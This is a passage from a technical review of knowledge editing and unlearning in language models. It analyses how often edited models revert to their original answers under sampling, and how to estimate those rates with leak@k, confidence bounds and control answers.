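A value of 0.44 means that the spread grew by 44%. A model that alternates between the old and new answers would show such growth, but so would one that adds irrelevant details or sometimes breaks down. For Llama 3, the prompt also included an instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure, so switching between answers and refusals would also increase the spread. The published figures combine both kinds of distance, so the growth from random draws can't be separated from the growth from the change of wording.

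In a small check with 20 main questions, human ratings of the responses to the edited questions fell most for ROME, the editor with the largest $\Delta U$ (0.54), from 3.05 to 2.40 on a scale of 0 to 5. AlphaEdit's ratings fell from 3.90 to 3.50, with a $\Delta U$ of 0.35. But when related questions are also counted, MEMIT's ratings fell most, although its $\Delta U$ was only 0.43. The spread may reflect real damage, but three editors are too few to establish a relationship between $\Delta U$ and the ratings.

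The most direct evidence of reversion comes from sampled responses after edits that scored a perfect 1.0 on the standard test. One AlphaEdit edit was meant to make the model answer "Yes" when asked whether the basketball player Klay Thompson had ever changed teams. The edited model said yes, then added that he had spent his entire career with the Golden State Warriors. After a MEMIT edit meant to move Franklin Roosevelt's presidency to 2022–2025, the model called the question a trick and gave 1933 to 1945. Another edit was meant to change Emmanuel Macron's birth year from 1977 to 1900, but the model still gave 1977. The old and new answers for that edit both began with "December 21", so a test of the first token could not distinguish them.

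Gu and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate failures, and the list contains at least one mistake, since the Macron text appears again under an edit about the integral of sin(x). The examples show that a model can revert to the original answer even when the edit has a perfect score, but they don't show how often this happens or whether a different temperature would have prevented it.

### The missing experiment

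As of December 2026, no published study appears to sample edited models at several temperatures or top-p values and count how often the original answer returns. The standard tests still don't use sampling. *FisherEdit* (2026) counts an edit as successful if the new answer has a higher average log-probability than the original, *KLOD* (2026) uses token accuracy with teacher forcing, and *HoReN* (2026) uses greedy decoding and cuts the output to the length of the target answer.

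*In-Context Editing* (2024) compares temperatures from 0.1 to 100, but these seem to be part of the training procedure. The paper reports 100% edit success at temperature 100, and a model that decoded its answers at that temperature would pick almost uniformly from its whole vocabulary, so it would be very unlikely to get every answer right.

Large shifts in opposite directions can cancel out, as the TOFU results show, so a small net change in recall does not necessarily mean that temperature makes little difference to individual facts. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), complete recall by four recent open models, all unedited, on 1,094 questions changed by at most 0.46 percentage points between temperatures 0 and 1. This is a net change, and the study's paired significance test is also based on net change, because it compares the number of answers that improved with the number that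 got worse.

Park and colleagues report average probabilities that are the nearest substitute for the missing experiment. After MEMIT edits to Llama 3, the new answer had an average probability of 70.6% when the prompt began with a sentence related to the old answer. The success rate on the same kind of prompt, over 10 tokens, was 86.5%. Sampling at temperature 1 with no cut-off would start with something other than the new answer in about 29% of draws. The averages don't show how many of those draws would give the old answer.

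The odds rule and the nucleus threshold apply to any model that samples from a softmax, so both carry over from unlearning to editing. The model's tendency to commit to an answer after an early token should carry over too. The leakage rates from unlearning don't transfer, because unlearning installs no replacement answer. After unlearning, the most likely token may have a low probability, and the nucleus then admits many alternatives. A successful edit gives the new answer most of the probability on the edit prompt, so a moderate top-p can exclude the old answer.

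Lowering the temperature or top-p no longer protects the edit when the prompt favours the original answer. On the adversarial prompts that Xie and colleagues selected, the original answer had an average probability of about 57%, and the new one about 14%. For a single prompt with those probabilities, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise the original answer's share of the two answers' combined probability from 80% to 94%, and a top-p of 0.5 would leave only the original answer.

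## Repeated generation and the chance of at least one old answer

The edited model and its decoding settings together fix the chance $q$ that a single draw gives the original answer. If $k$ draws are independent, all of them avoid the original answer with probability $(1-q)^k$, so the chance of getting it at least once is

$$P_k = 1-(1-q)^k$$

An edit with a 15% chance of reverting per draw has an 80% chance of reverting at least once in ten draws. If a lower temperature cuts the per-draw chance to 3.4%, the chance over ten draws is still 29%. At 1% per draw, it is 10% over ten draws and 63% over a hundred. If the per-draw chance is $q$, it takes about $0.7/q$ draws to reach an even chance of at least one reversion.

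Draws are independent when each starts from the same prompt with fresh randomness. The answer to a follow-up question in the same conversation isn't an independent draw, because the first answer is now part of the context.

The value of $q$ also depends on what counts as a reversion. For example, the failure rate on Park and colleagues' strict test is only an upper limit on $q$, because it includes outputs with neither answer and outputs that mention the old answer harmlessly.

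### Averages over unequal edits

Suppose 100 edits all pass under greedy decoding. For 90 of them $q$ is 0.001, and for the other ten it is 0.4, with the new answer at 0.6. The mean chance of reversion is 4.1% per draw. Applying the formula to that mean gives a very different result from applying it to each edit and then averaging:

| Draws per edit | Edits expected to revert at least once | Figure implied by the mean |
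|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 10.8% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 18.6% | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 66.9% | nearly 100% |

Almost all of the ten weak edits revert within ten draws, and after that they can't add to the count. The other 90 rarely revert until the number of draws reaches the hundreds. Because $1-(1-q)^k$ is concave in $q$, its average over unequal edits is always below its value at the average $q$.

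Working backwards from repeated draws has the opposite problem. A tester who knew only that 10.8% of edits reverted within ten draws, and assumed that all edits were alike, would infer a per-draw rate of 1.1%, about a quarter of the true mean. In general, if a share $\bar{P}_k$ of edits is expected to revert within $k$ draws, the mean per-draw rate $\bar{q}$ satisfies

$$1-(1-\bar{P}_k)^{1/k} \;\le\; \bar{q} \;\le\; \bar{P}_k$$

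The lower limit applies when all edits are equally weak, and the upper one when some edits always revert and the rest never do.

Variation between wordings of the same question has the opposite effect and raises the chance of at least one old answer. Suppose a user asks about one edited fact in ten different wordings, nine with a $q$ of 0.001 and one with a $q$ of 0.4. The mean is again 4.1%, but the chance of at least one old answer is 41%, compared with 34% if every wording had the mean $q$. Almost all of that 41% comes from the one wording with the high $q$.

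Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied the same averaging effect using Pythia models' repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems. On any one problem, the chance of failing every attempt fell exponentially with the number of attempts, $k$. Averaged over the problems, it fell only as a power of $k$, because a few problems had such low success rates that they stayed unsolved even after a very large number of attempts.

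They proved that this happens when the density of per-attempt success rates $q$ near zero follows a power law, $Cq^{b-1}$. The share of problems still unsolved after $k$ attempts then falls in proportion to $k^{-b}$. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same relationship. This relationship would also apply to edits, with reversion in place of success. For example, if the chance of reversion per draw, $q$, were spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 across edits, about 10% of edits would still not have reverted after 100 draws. If every edit had the mean value of 0.05, only 0.6% would remain.

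### Estimating the chance from a sample

In unlearning, the usual measure of repeated leakage is leak@k, which Reisizadeh and colleagues define as the expected highest score among $k$ responses:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\right]$$

Each score $S_j$ lies between 0 (no leak) and 1 (a full leak). If scores can only be 0 or 1, leak@k for a single question is exactly $1-(1-q)^k$. A benchmark's leak@k is the average over its questions.

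The simplest estimate is to draw $k$ responses and take the highest score. This is correct on average but noisy, because a single set of draws gives only a yes or a no. A better method is to draw a larger number $n$ of responses, count the $c$ that leak, and compute the share of all possible sets of $k$ responses that contain at least one leak:

$$\widehat{\text{leak@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

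Suppose two of ten responses leak and $k$ is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten responses, and 56 of them contain no leaks, so the estimate is $1 - 56/120$, or 0.533. Any three of the responses are three independent draws, so averaging over all 120 sets keeps the expected value correct and reduces the noise. Putting the observed leakage rate of 0.2 into $1-(1-q)^3$ would give 0.488, but this method is too low on average, again because the function is concave.

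With graded scores, the estimator averages the highest score in each set of k responses. If four responses score 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, the six possible pairs have highest scores of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, so leak@2 is 0.67. A graded leak@k is hard to interpret as a probability, since 0.5 could mean that half the questions leak completely or that all of them leak half an answer. A yes-or-no score suits editing better, because an edited model's reply usually either gives the old answer or doesn't.

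The estimator can't be used for $k$ larger than the number of draws, and it returns zero for every $k$ if no draw gives the old answer. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the per-problem rates and use it to predict the results of more attempts. On synthetic data, this cut the error in the estimated power-law exponent by about a factor of ten compared with fitting a line to the averages. An editing test could predict rare reversions the same way, but the prediction would depend on the assumed shape of the distribution near zero, where the test has the least data.

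### Forgotten facts over 128 draws

The TOFU test has 400 questions about 20 invented authors. A separate language model judged whether each response implied the correct answer. The table gives leak@k for the original model, four unlearned versions, and the model retrained without the facts. Each value is estimated from 200 responses per question, sampled at temperature 1 with no cut-off.

| Model | 1 draw | 8 draws | 32 draws | 128 draws |
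|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.886 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.725 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.437 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.372 | 0.602 |
| Retrained without the facts | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.508 | 0.622 |

NPO's leakage rises from 0.206 at one draw to 0.745 at 128. If every question had the same 20.6% chance of leaking per draw, leakage would grow much faster, and leak@8 would be 0.84 instead of 0.476. Reisizadeh and colleagues summarise the growth with a power law in which each doubling of the draws cuts the share of questions that have not yet leaked by about 14% for NPO and 10% for the retrained model.

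The retrained model reaches 0.622 at 128 draws through guessing and lenient scoring, which already explained much of the apparent leakage at one draw. The gap between NPO and the retrained model grows to 0.123. This gap is evidence that some information survives, but it is far smaller than NPO's own score.

Some answers are easy to guess. One question is about an author's gender identity, and the judge accepts any response that places the author in the LGBTQ+ community. With enough draws, a model with no information about the author will probably generate such a response at least once. A question in MUSE-News is about the new number of a Polish bus route, previously 666. The retrained model gave the correct answer, 669, in at least one of 64 responses. It may have generated a nearby number by chance, or learned the answer from another news story.

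BLUR-NPO leaks less than the retrained model, which never had the facts, at every number of draws in the table. Training may have pushed the BLUR-NPO model away from the correct answers, including ones it would otherwise have guessed, so its lower leakage doesn't prove that BLUR-NPO erases facts more thoroughly than retraining does.

The ranking of methods can also change with the number of draws. LoUK leaks less than half as much as BLUR-NPO at one draw but more at 128, probably because its leaks are rarer on each question but spread over more questions. BLUR-NPO would therefore rank higher in a test for persistent attackers, even though LoUK does better on a single draw.

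These differences are larger than the sampling noise. When Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated the measurement 25 times on a model with a leak@128 of about 0.83, the standard deviation was 0.007. Generating all 80,000 TOFU responses took about ten minutes with this one-billion-parameter model, and scoring them took another half hour.

Later studies report similarly high figures but have no retrained model for comparison. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports leak@64 on TOFU of 73.7% to 96.7% across five unlearning methods, whose single-output scores are 13% to 22%. The highest figure, for a method called RMU, is above the 84.3% for the model before unlearning. Unlearning is unlikely to have taught the model the answers, so RMU's score probably reflects more varied guesses or errors by the judge.

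Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested larger models with only five draws per question, at temperature 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95. They counted how many of the questions on which unlearning had appeared to succeed were answered correctly at least once. For NPO on single-fact questions, the share was 49% for Llama-3.1-8B, 30% for Qwen3-14B and 39% for Qwen3-32B. The 49% figure implies a mean rate of correct answers between 13% and 49% per draw, depending on how much the rate varies between questions.

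Guessing could inflate these figures as well. One example question in the paper asks in which sport Hope Solo played as a goalkeeper. A model that had forgotten Solo entirely could still guess football. Under its instructions, the judge should also mark a response as correct if the true answer appears anywhere in it, so a list of several sports would pass if it included football.

### The control an editing test needs

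A retrained model is a good control in unlearning because it shows how often a model that never knew the fact would give the answer anyway. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) also use one as their reference in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, but note that it is practical only for evaluation. For a fact learned in pretraining, the whole model would have to be trained again without any text that states the fact. Their leakage test takes less compute. It checks whether an outsider could distinguish the unlearned model's responses about the deleted data from its responses about generic or synthetic data.

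An editing test can make a similar comparison within a single prompt. An edited model might say "Theresa May" because the old association survived, or because it is choosing among famous British politicians. If $g$ is the chance that it would name May without the old association, and $a$ is what that association adds, then

$$q_{\text{old}} = g + a$$

Sampling measures only the sum $a + g$. To estimate $g$, the tester has to count how often a comparable wrong answer that was never the model's answer appears in the same draws. Subtracting that rate from the old answer's rate gives an estimate of $a$.

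Jeremy Corbyn would be a reasonable control because he led the opposition while May was prime minister and never held the office himself. Gordon Brown would be a poor control because he was prime minister from 2007 to 2010, and the model's training data includes that fact. The control should also be about as prominent as the original answer, and the tester should search for the same kinds of aliases for both. Several controls are better than one, since any single name may be unusually likely or unlikely for reasons unrelated to the edit.

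*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* uses a multiple-choice test that is close to this design. Each question offers the pre-edit answer, the post-edit answer, an unrelated answer and an "uncertain" option. If an edited model chose the old answer much more often than the unrelated one, that would suggest the old association remained. But the unrelated answer may be too implausible for a model to choose even when guessing, and choosing from a list differs from writing an answer freely. Park and Jo already search each output for both the old and new answers, so adding control answers and repeated draws would be a small change to their method.

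Testers should compare the old answer's rate with the control's per draw, or at a modest number of draws. Suppose the old answer appears in 3% of draws and the control in 2%. In 100 draws, the chance of seeing the old answer at least once is 95%, and the chance of seeing the control is 87%. If sampling has no cut-off, every possible answer has a positive probability, so both figures approach 100% as the draws continue, and a high leak@k alone is weak evidence of what the model remembers. Distinguishing 3% from 2% reliably on a single prompt takes about 2,000 draws, but a tester can pool the comparison over many edits.

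The control matters for judging an editing method, but an operator should also track the raw rate, because an old answer produced by chance is just as wrong as one the edit failed to remove.

### Upper bounds and sample sizes

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, proposed reporting an upper bound on leakage instead of a single greedy result. If $S$ of $n$ draws leak, their bound for a yes-or-no score is

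$$M_{\text{bin}} = B(1-\alpha;\; S+1,\; n-S)$$

where $B$ is a quantile of the beta distribution with the two parameters shown. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound from 1934. It is at least as high as the true leakage rate with probability $1-\alpha$ or more, whatever the model's output distribution looks like.

They applied the method to a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. A response counted as a leak if it contained the keyword for its question. The unlearning looked successful under greedy decoding, but for 38% of the questions, the upper bound on expected leakage was above 10%.

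The upper bounds are high because many responses leaked, not because the sample was small. With the study's default settings of 1,024 draws and $\alpha = 0.01$, a bound above 10% requires roughly 80 leaking responses, or about 8% of the draws. The study sampled with a top-p of 0.9, which excludes the least likely tokens, so the leaks did not depend on them. It had no retrained control, and keyword matching can count accidental mentions. These limitations matter more for yes-or-no questions than for a question whose answer is "Hermione", which a model is much less likely to guess.

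When no draw leaks, the bound simplifies to $1-\alpha^{1/n}$. It is the largest $q$ for which $n$ clean draws in a row would still have a probability of $\alpha$. At 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05, and because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3,

$$q_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 draws without the old answer, the bound is 3%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 such draws in total, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the old answer appears once in $n$ draws, the bound is about $4.7/n$, and if it appears twice, about $6.3/n$.

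Scholten and colleagues also give a bound for graded scores, which is much looser because it covers every possible threshold at once. With 1,024 draws and $\alpha = 0.01$, it can't go below 4.7% even if no response leaks, compared with 0.45% for the yes-or-no bound.

Pooling draws over many edits gives a tight bound on the average reversion rate but not on the rate for each edit. If a tester takes 30 draws from each of 100 edits and never sees an old answer, the average rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, but any one of those edits could still have a rate of almost 10%.

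The number of draws should therefore depend on what the tester is looking for. In the example with 90 strong edits and ten weak ones, ten draws per edit, or 1,000 in total, would expose each weak edit with 99.4% probability. Showing that the original answer's probability is below 0.1% for each of the other 90 would take about 270,000 draws. For very small rates, calculating that probability directly from the model's token probabilities takes less computation than sampling, although it can miss replies that reach the old answer through a different sequence of tokens.

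### One user and a service that answers many times

A user who asks once has probability $q$ of getting the old answer, however many other people ask the same question. A service that gives $N$ independent answers will give $Nq$ old ones on average. If $q$ is 0.001 and the service gives 10,000 answers a day, it will average ten old answers a day and is almost certain to give at least one.

Leak@k was designed for a user who asks repeatedly. In unlearning, a single leak can do all the damage, because an attacker needs to extract a private address only once. An outdated fact is usually public already and does harm when people believe it, so the expected number of wrong answers is normally the better measure for an edit. The chance of at least one wrong answer matters when a single error would be serious, such as when a medical system gives an old drug dosage.

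The expected number of old answers also depends on which facts people ask about. In the mixed example, 4.1% of answers are old if people ask about all 100 edits equally often. With the same model and decoding settings, the share rises to 20% if half of all questions concern the ten weak edits.

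## Whether probability margins predict reversion better than greedy success

All 100 edits in the mixed example pass under greedy decoding, including the ten weak edits that revert in 40% of draws. The probability margin separates the two groups, because the new answer is ahead of the original by only 0.2 on the weak edits and by nearly 1 on the strong ones.

That comparison is almost too easy, since the margin and the samples come from the same prompt. Users word their questions differently from the edit prompt, and developers often train a model further after editing it. There is little evidence on whether a margin on the edit prompt predicts reversion in those conditions, and the results are mixed.

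### When the prompt stays the same

If the only possible outputs are the new and original answers, each one token long, greedy decoding gives the new answer whenever its log-odds margin $\ell$ over the original is positive, and sampling at temperature $T$ gives the original with probability $1/(1+e^{\ell/T})$. The margin therefore determines the greedy answer and, at a given $T$, the reversion rate. Greedy success implies only that the reversion rate is below one half. The best prediction of reversion from the margin is thus never worse than the best prediction from greedy success, and it is better whenever the successful edits have different margins.

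The argument weakens when a third answer holds much of the probability. Suppose one edit leaves the new answer at 0.30, the original at 0.05 and a third answer at 0.40, while a second edit leaves the new answer at 0.625 and the original at 0.375. Both have a probability margin of 0.25, but the first reverts in 5% of draws and the second in 37.5%. Greedy success ranks the two edits in the wrong order, because greedy decoding returns the third answer after the first edit and the new answer after the second. The log-odds margin $\ell$ ranks this pair correctly, but it is the same when the new and original answers have probabilities of 0.04 and 0.02 as when they have 0.66 and 0.33, although the reversion rates are 2% and 33%. At temperature 1 with no cut-off, the residual probability equals the reversion rate, so it predicts reversion better than either margin.

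When answers have more than one token, greedy decoding can return the less probable answer, so greedy success may not match the sign of the margin. Suppose an edit changes the answer from Theresa May to Boris Johnson. If "Boris" has probability 0.40 and "Johnson" follows it with probability 0.80, the new name has probability 0.32. If "Theresa" has probability 0.36 and "May" follows it with probability 0.95, the old name has probability 0.342. Greedy decoding returns Boris Johnson because "Boris" is the more probable first token, but sampling returns Theresa May slightly more often.

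Top-p truncation removes the margin's advantage over greedy success on strong edits. With a top-p of 0.9 at temperature 1, an edit that gives the new answer a probability of 0.92 and one that gives it 0.999 both have a reversion rate of zero at that token. Greedy success is the right measure for a system that decodes greedily. Neither measure detects a return to the old answer later in a reply that first gives the new one, which is one reason Park and colleagues searched the generated text instead of comparing probabilities.

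### Small margins and changed answers in unedited models

Research on unedited models gives some reason to expect that a margin measured on one prompt helps predict answers to other prompts. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) reports how six models' answers changed when the researchers altered the French text of the questions, not the models. They sorted the questions that each model had answered correctly into quarters by the gap between its two most probable answers. The quarter with the smallest gaps had the highest share of answers that became wrong, in all six models and at both levels of alteration.

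*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives a mathematical account of a similar effect, in which compressing a model changes its top answer. If the change adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every logit, the gap between two tokens moves with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. For one-token answers that gap is $\ell$, so the chance that the trailing answer overtakes the leading one is

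$$P(\text{overtake}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\ell}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 1$, a margin of 1 is lost 24% of the time and a margin of 4 only 0.2% of the time. Real compression methods come fairly close to this model. For the same overall change in the output distribution, the idealised noise changes about 14% more answers than they do.

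For edits, the weak point is the assumption that $\sigma$ is the same for every fact. A model learns an ordinary fact from many wordings, whereas an editor typically optimises the new answer on one. Rewording the question could easily shift an edited fact's logits much more than an unedited fact's. If so, an edited fact and an unedited fact with the same margin would have different risks.

### Old answers to multi-step questions

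*Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to predicting reversion from one prompt to another. Zhang and colleagues suspected that leftover knowledge of an edited fact leads the model back to old answers on questions that depend on that fact. If an edit changes the US president from Obama to Biden, a model that still partly associates the office with Obama may name Michelle as the president's wife.

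They measured what was left with a Retain Score. It takes the original answer's logit $D_o$ on the edited fact's own prompt and standardises it by the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_D$ of all the logits at that position:

$$\text{RS} = \frac{D_o - \mu}{\sigma_D}$$

In unedited GPT-J, facts with higher scores were more likely to get correct answers, so the score tracks what the model knows. GPT-J was then edited with ROME and tested on multi-step questions from MQuAKE. Some of these depend on more than one edited fact, so the scores for each question's edits were added together, and the questions were sorted by total into seven ranges, from below 2.2 to above 15.6. As the total rose, the model gave the original answer more often and the correct new one less often.

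This is evidence that the residual on one prompt predicts reversion on another, but it has problems. A question that depends on three edited facts gets the sum of three scores, so its total can be high even if each residual is small. It probably also gives the model more chances to follow the old chain of facts. Well-known facts are another problem, because the model may keep higher scores for them and know their old consequences better. The published result is a chart of grouped questions, with no correlation coefficient or comparison with greedy success.

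The Retain Score also isn't a margin, since it leaves out the new answer. Subtracting the original answer's score from the new answer's would have been easy, and would give $\ell/\sigma_D$. Zhang, Fang and colleagues later built an editor that suppresses the original answer directly, and it improved multi-step answers, which makes a causal link more plausible.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Outdated Issue Aware Decoding for Reasoning Questions on Edited Knowledge*, compared GPT-J's output distributions before and after editing on zsRE questions that need one step of reasoning from the edited fact. They also calculated an outdated-token rate, the share of generated tokens that appear in the unedited model's answer but not in the correct new one.

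| Editor | Change in output distribution | Outdated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.23 | 48.8% |
| MEMIT | 9.16 | 30.4% |
| ROME | 16.83 | 15.6% |
| IKE | 19.15 | 12.4% |

(The study calls its measure of change the Jensen–Shannon divergence, though the formula it prints is the average of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences.)

Across all four editors, the less an editor changed the distribution, the more of the old answer came back. But this ordering would occur by chance one time in 24, and the top row, fine-tuning, is hardly an edit. It produced an exact match on only 0.1% of the edit prompts themselves, compared with 99.7% for IKE, so greedy success would have singled it out just as well.

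Sun and colleagues also measured the change in the model's distribution on the same questions they used to count outdated tokens. A model whose distribution hardly moves will keep giving much the same answers, so their result belongs mostly with the same-prompt argument. A larger change also does not mean a better answer. ROME left half as many outdated tokens as MEMIT, but its word-overlap score against the correct answers was slightly lower (31.7 against 33.0).

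### Large margins that fail in a new format

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, come closest to comparing margins with greedy success. They made 1,000 zsRE edits in sequence with three editors: AlphaEdit; RLEdit, which trains an editing network by reinforcement learning; and UltraEdit, which needs no training. They recorded the average log-odds margin of the new answer over the unedited model's answer, and the share of freely generated answers that matched the target exactly.

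They then gave the edited Llama 3 a multiple-choice question that listed the old and new answers. In a harder version, they put a passage written to support the old answer before the question.

| Model and editor | Margin, edit prompt | Margin, paraphrase | Exact match, edit prompt | Chooses new answer | Chooses new answer after passage for the old one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no edit | – | – | 18.1% | 33.7% | 14.0% |
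| AlphaEdit | 14.40 | 10.94 | 78.0% | 79.4% | 5.9% |
| RLEdit | 8.17 | 6.65 | 72.5% | 41.9% | 15.9% |
| UltraEdit | 2.95 | 0.99 | 58.5% | 37.3% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5, AlphaEdit | 3.41 | 4.32 | 64.0% | – | – |
| RLEdit | 3.39 | 2.95 | 42.9% | – | – |
| UltraEdit | −7.28 | −7.69 | 23.3% | – | – |

Gu, Huang and colleagues conclude that margins can mislead, and they point to RLEdit. A margin of 8.17 means odds of about 3,500 to 1, yet the model chose the new answer less than half the time. As a statement about absolute size, that is right. (An average can hide edits with negative margins, and whole-answer log-probabilities also depend on how long each answer is.)

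The margin did rather well at ranking the editors on Llama 3, though. AlphaEdit and RLEdit are only 5.5 points apart on exact match but 37.5 points apart on the multiple-choice test, and their margins are also far apart. On Qwen2.5, by contrast, the two editors have practically the same margin on the edit prompt, while their exact-match rates differ by 21 points.

Margins predicted reversion worst in the last column. AlphaEdit had by far the largest margin, but after a passage supporting the old answer, it chose the new answer least often, even less often than the unedited model. Xie and colleagues had already found AlphaEdit vulnerable to text about the old answer. A large margin on the plain prompt evidently gives little protection when the prompt includes text supporting the old answer.

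Reversed questions are a simpler case of the same problem. In tests on Llama 3, *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) found that editing barely changed the probability of the original answer to a reversed question, and with most methods that answer remained much more probable than the desired one. The margin on the edit prompt is therefore of little use for predicting how the model will answer the reversed question.

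### After further training

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested how well edits survive later training on unrelated material. They picked 50 CounterFact facts that the unedited model got right by a clear margin over the next answer, edited them, and compared them with 100 unedited facts chosen in the same way. They kept editing until the loss fell below a threshold, so every edit succeeded. They then fine-tuned the models on web text, other CounterFact facts, film reviews or instructions, after removing any text that mentioned the tested facts.

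After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answers had an average probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for the unedited facts. The edits still survived fine-tuning on web text less well than the unedited facts did. Editing had already cut correct recall of the unedited facts from 100% to around 80%, but fine-tuning hardly reduced it further.

One edit made Apple the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 instead of Microsoft:

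| Stage | Most probable next tokens |
|---|---|
| Before editing | Microsoft 0.258, Nokia 0.201, "the" 0.107 |
| After editing | Apple 0.992, Nokia 0.004, Google 0.001 |
| 0.4 epochs of fine-tuning | Apple 0.297, Intel 0.179, Nokia 0.004 |
| 0.8 epochs | Intel 0.183, Apple 0.126, IBM 0.056 |
| 2 epochs | Intel 0.247, Nokia 0.147, Google 0.08 |

The log-odds between Apple and Intel changed by more than 7 in two passes through the training data. In the Gaussian model, the edited fact has a much higher $\sigma$ than the pretrained facts, enough to cancel a very large margin.

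This counts against margins as a predictor of whether an edit survives, but much less as a predictor of reversion, because Microsoft never returned to the top three. Across the 50 edits, the original answer's probability stayed low, and the model mostly drifted to related terms. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* likewise found that later training can produce answers that are neither the new one nor the original. A very small residual after editing was followed by very little reversion, as a margin would predict. The filtering may also have kept reversion low, since ordinary training data often states outdated facts outright, which could bring more of them back.

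The comparison was also between edited and pretrained facts, not between edits with large and small margins. Nearly all the edits had the same very high probability, so the study couldn't have shown whether edits with smaller margins do worse. Survival did depend on which layers the later training changed. When Wen and Zhang froze the first 40 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, edits in an early layer survived as well as pretrained facts. Two edits with the same margin can therefore differ greatly in how well they survive.

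Unlearning research shows a similar split between detecting what a model knows now and predicting what will return. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, assessed 20 metrics on TOFU, first by how well each separated 30 models trained on the facts to be unlearned from 30 that had never seen them, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The probability of the correct answer scored 0.816, and ROUGE, which measures a generated answer's word overlap with the correct one, scored 0.722. Truth Ratio, which resembles a margin because it compares the correct answer's probability with those of wrong answers, scored 0.947. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a benchmark built on more than 450 models, also found that Truth Ratio did this better than raw probability or ROUGE.

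Lee and colleagues then trained the unlearned models on the forgotten facts for one epoch and checked whether each metric changed as much as it did in a model learning those facts for the first time. On a scale where 1 means identical changes, Truth Ratio scored 0.234 and plain probability 0.642. Truth Ratio, the margin-like measure, was therefore the best of the three at detecting retained knowledge, but its value before retraining poorly predicted what followed. These results rank whole models, and they concern removing facts without replacing them.

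An experiment on learning rather than editing is more encouraging about individual facts. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, taught Llama 3.1 8B the identifiers of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before training, greedy decoding got only 22 right. They also drew 50 answers per term at temperature 1 and counted a term as latent knowledge if at least one draw was correct. A model is unlikely to guess a seven-digit identifier by luck, so a correct draw is much stronger evidence of stored knowledge here than in most tests of leakage.

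The model learned the latent terms in 2.9 epochs on average and the rest in 11.4. Among the latent terms, those that came up in at least a tenth of the draws took 1.0 epoch, and those that came up less often took 3.4. After adjusting for how common each term is, the model learned latent terms at about 2.6 times the rate of the others. Low-probability answers that greedy decoding missed thus predicted what the model would soon output.

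By analogy, an original answer with a residual probability of 2% might return sooner after further training than one with 0.01%. But this experiment trained the model directly on the answers in question. Later training on unrelated text doesn't teach the old answer, and Wen and Zhang's results suggest that it seldom returns under those conditions.

### Calibration after editing

A model is *calibrated* if answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The same-prompt argument doesn't require calibration, because at temperature 1 an answer with probability 0.8 appears in 80% of draws whether or not it is right. Calibration matters when someone uses a probability from one prompt to forecast how often the model will be right on others.

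Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, tested ten models with ROME, MEND and IKE. They sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|$$

Here $n_b$ of the $N$ answers fall into bin $b$, and $\text{acc}(b)$ and $\text{conf}(b)$ are their accuracy and average confidence. For Llama 3 8B edited with ROME on counterfactual Wikidata facts, the error was 0.048 on edit prompts and 0.143 on paraphrases.

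They also reported a signed version, average confidence minus accuracy. Adding it to the accuracy gives the average confidence, shown here in percent:

| Model and editor | Accuracy, edit prompt | Confidence | Accuracy, paraphrase | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 98.6 | 94.1 | 69.0 | 54.7 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 98.9 | 85.3 | 74.5 |
| MEND | 54.7 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 31.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, ROME | 98.8 | 92.5 | 64.2 | 55.6 |
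| IKE | 99.7 | 97.9 | 69.4 | 53.6 |
| MEND | 62.1 | 69.5 | 32.9 | 52.3 |

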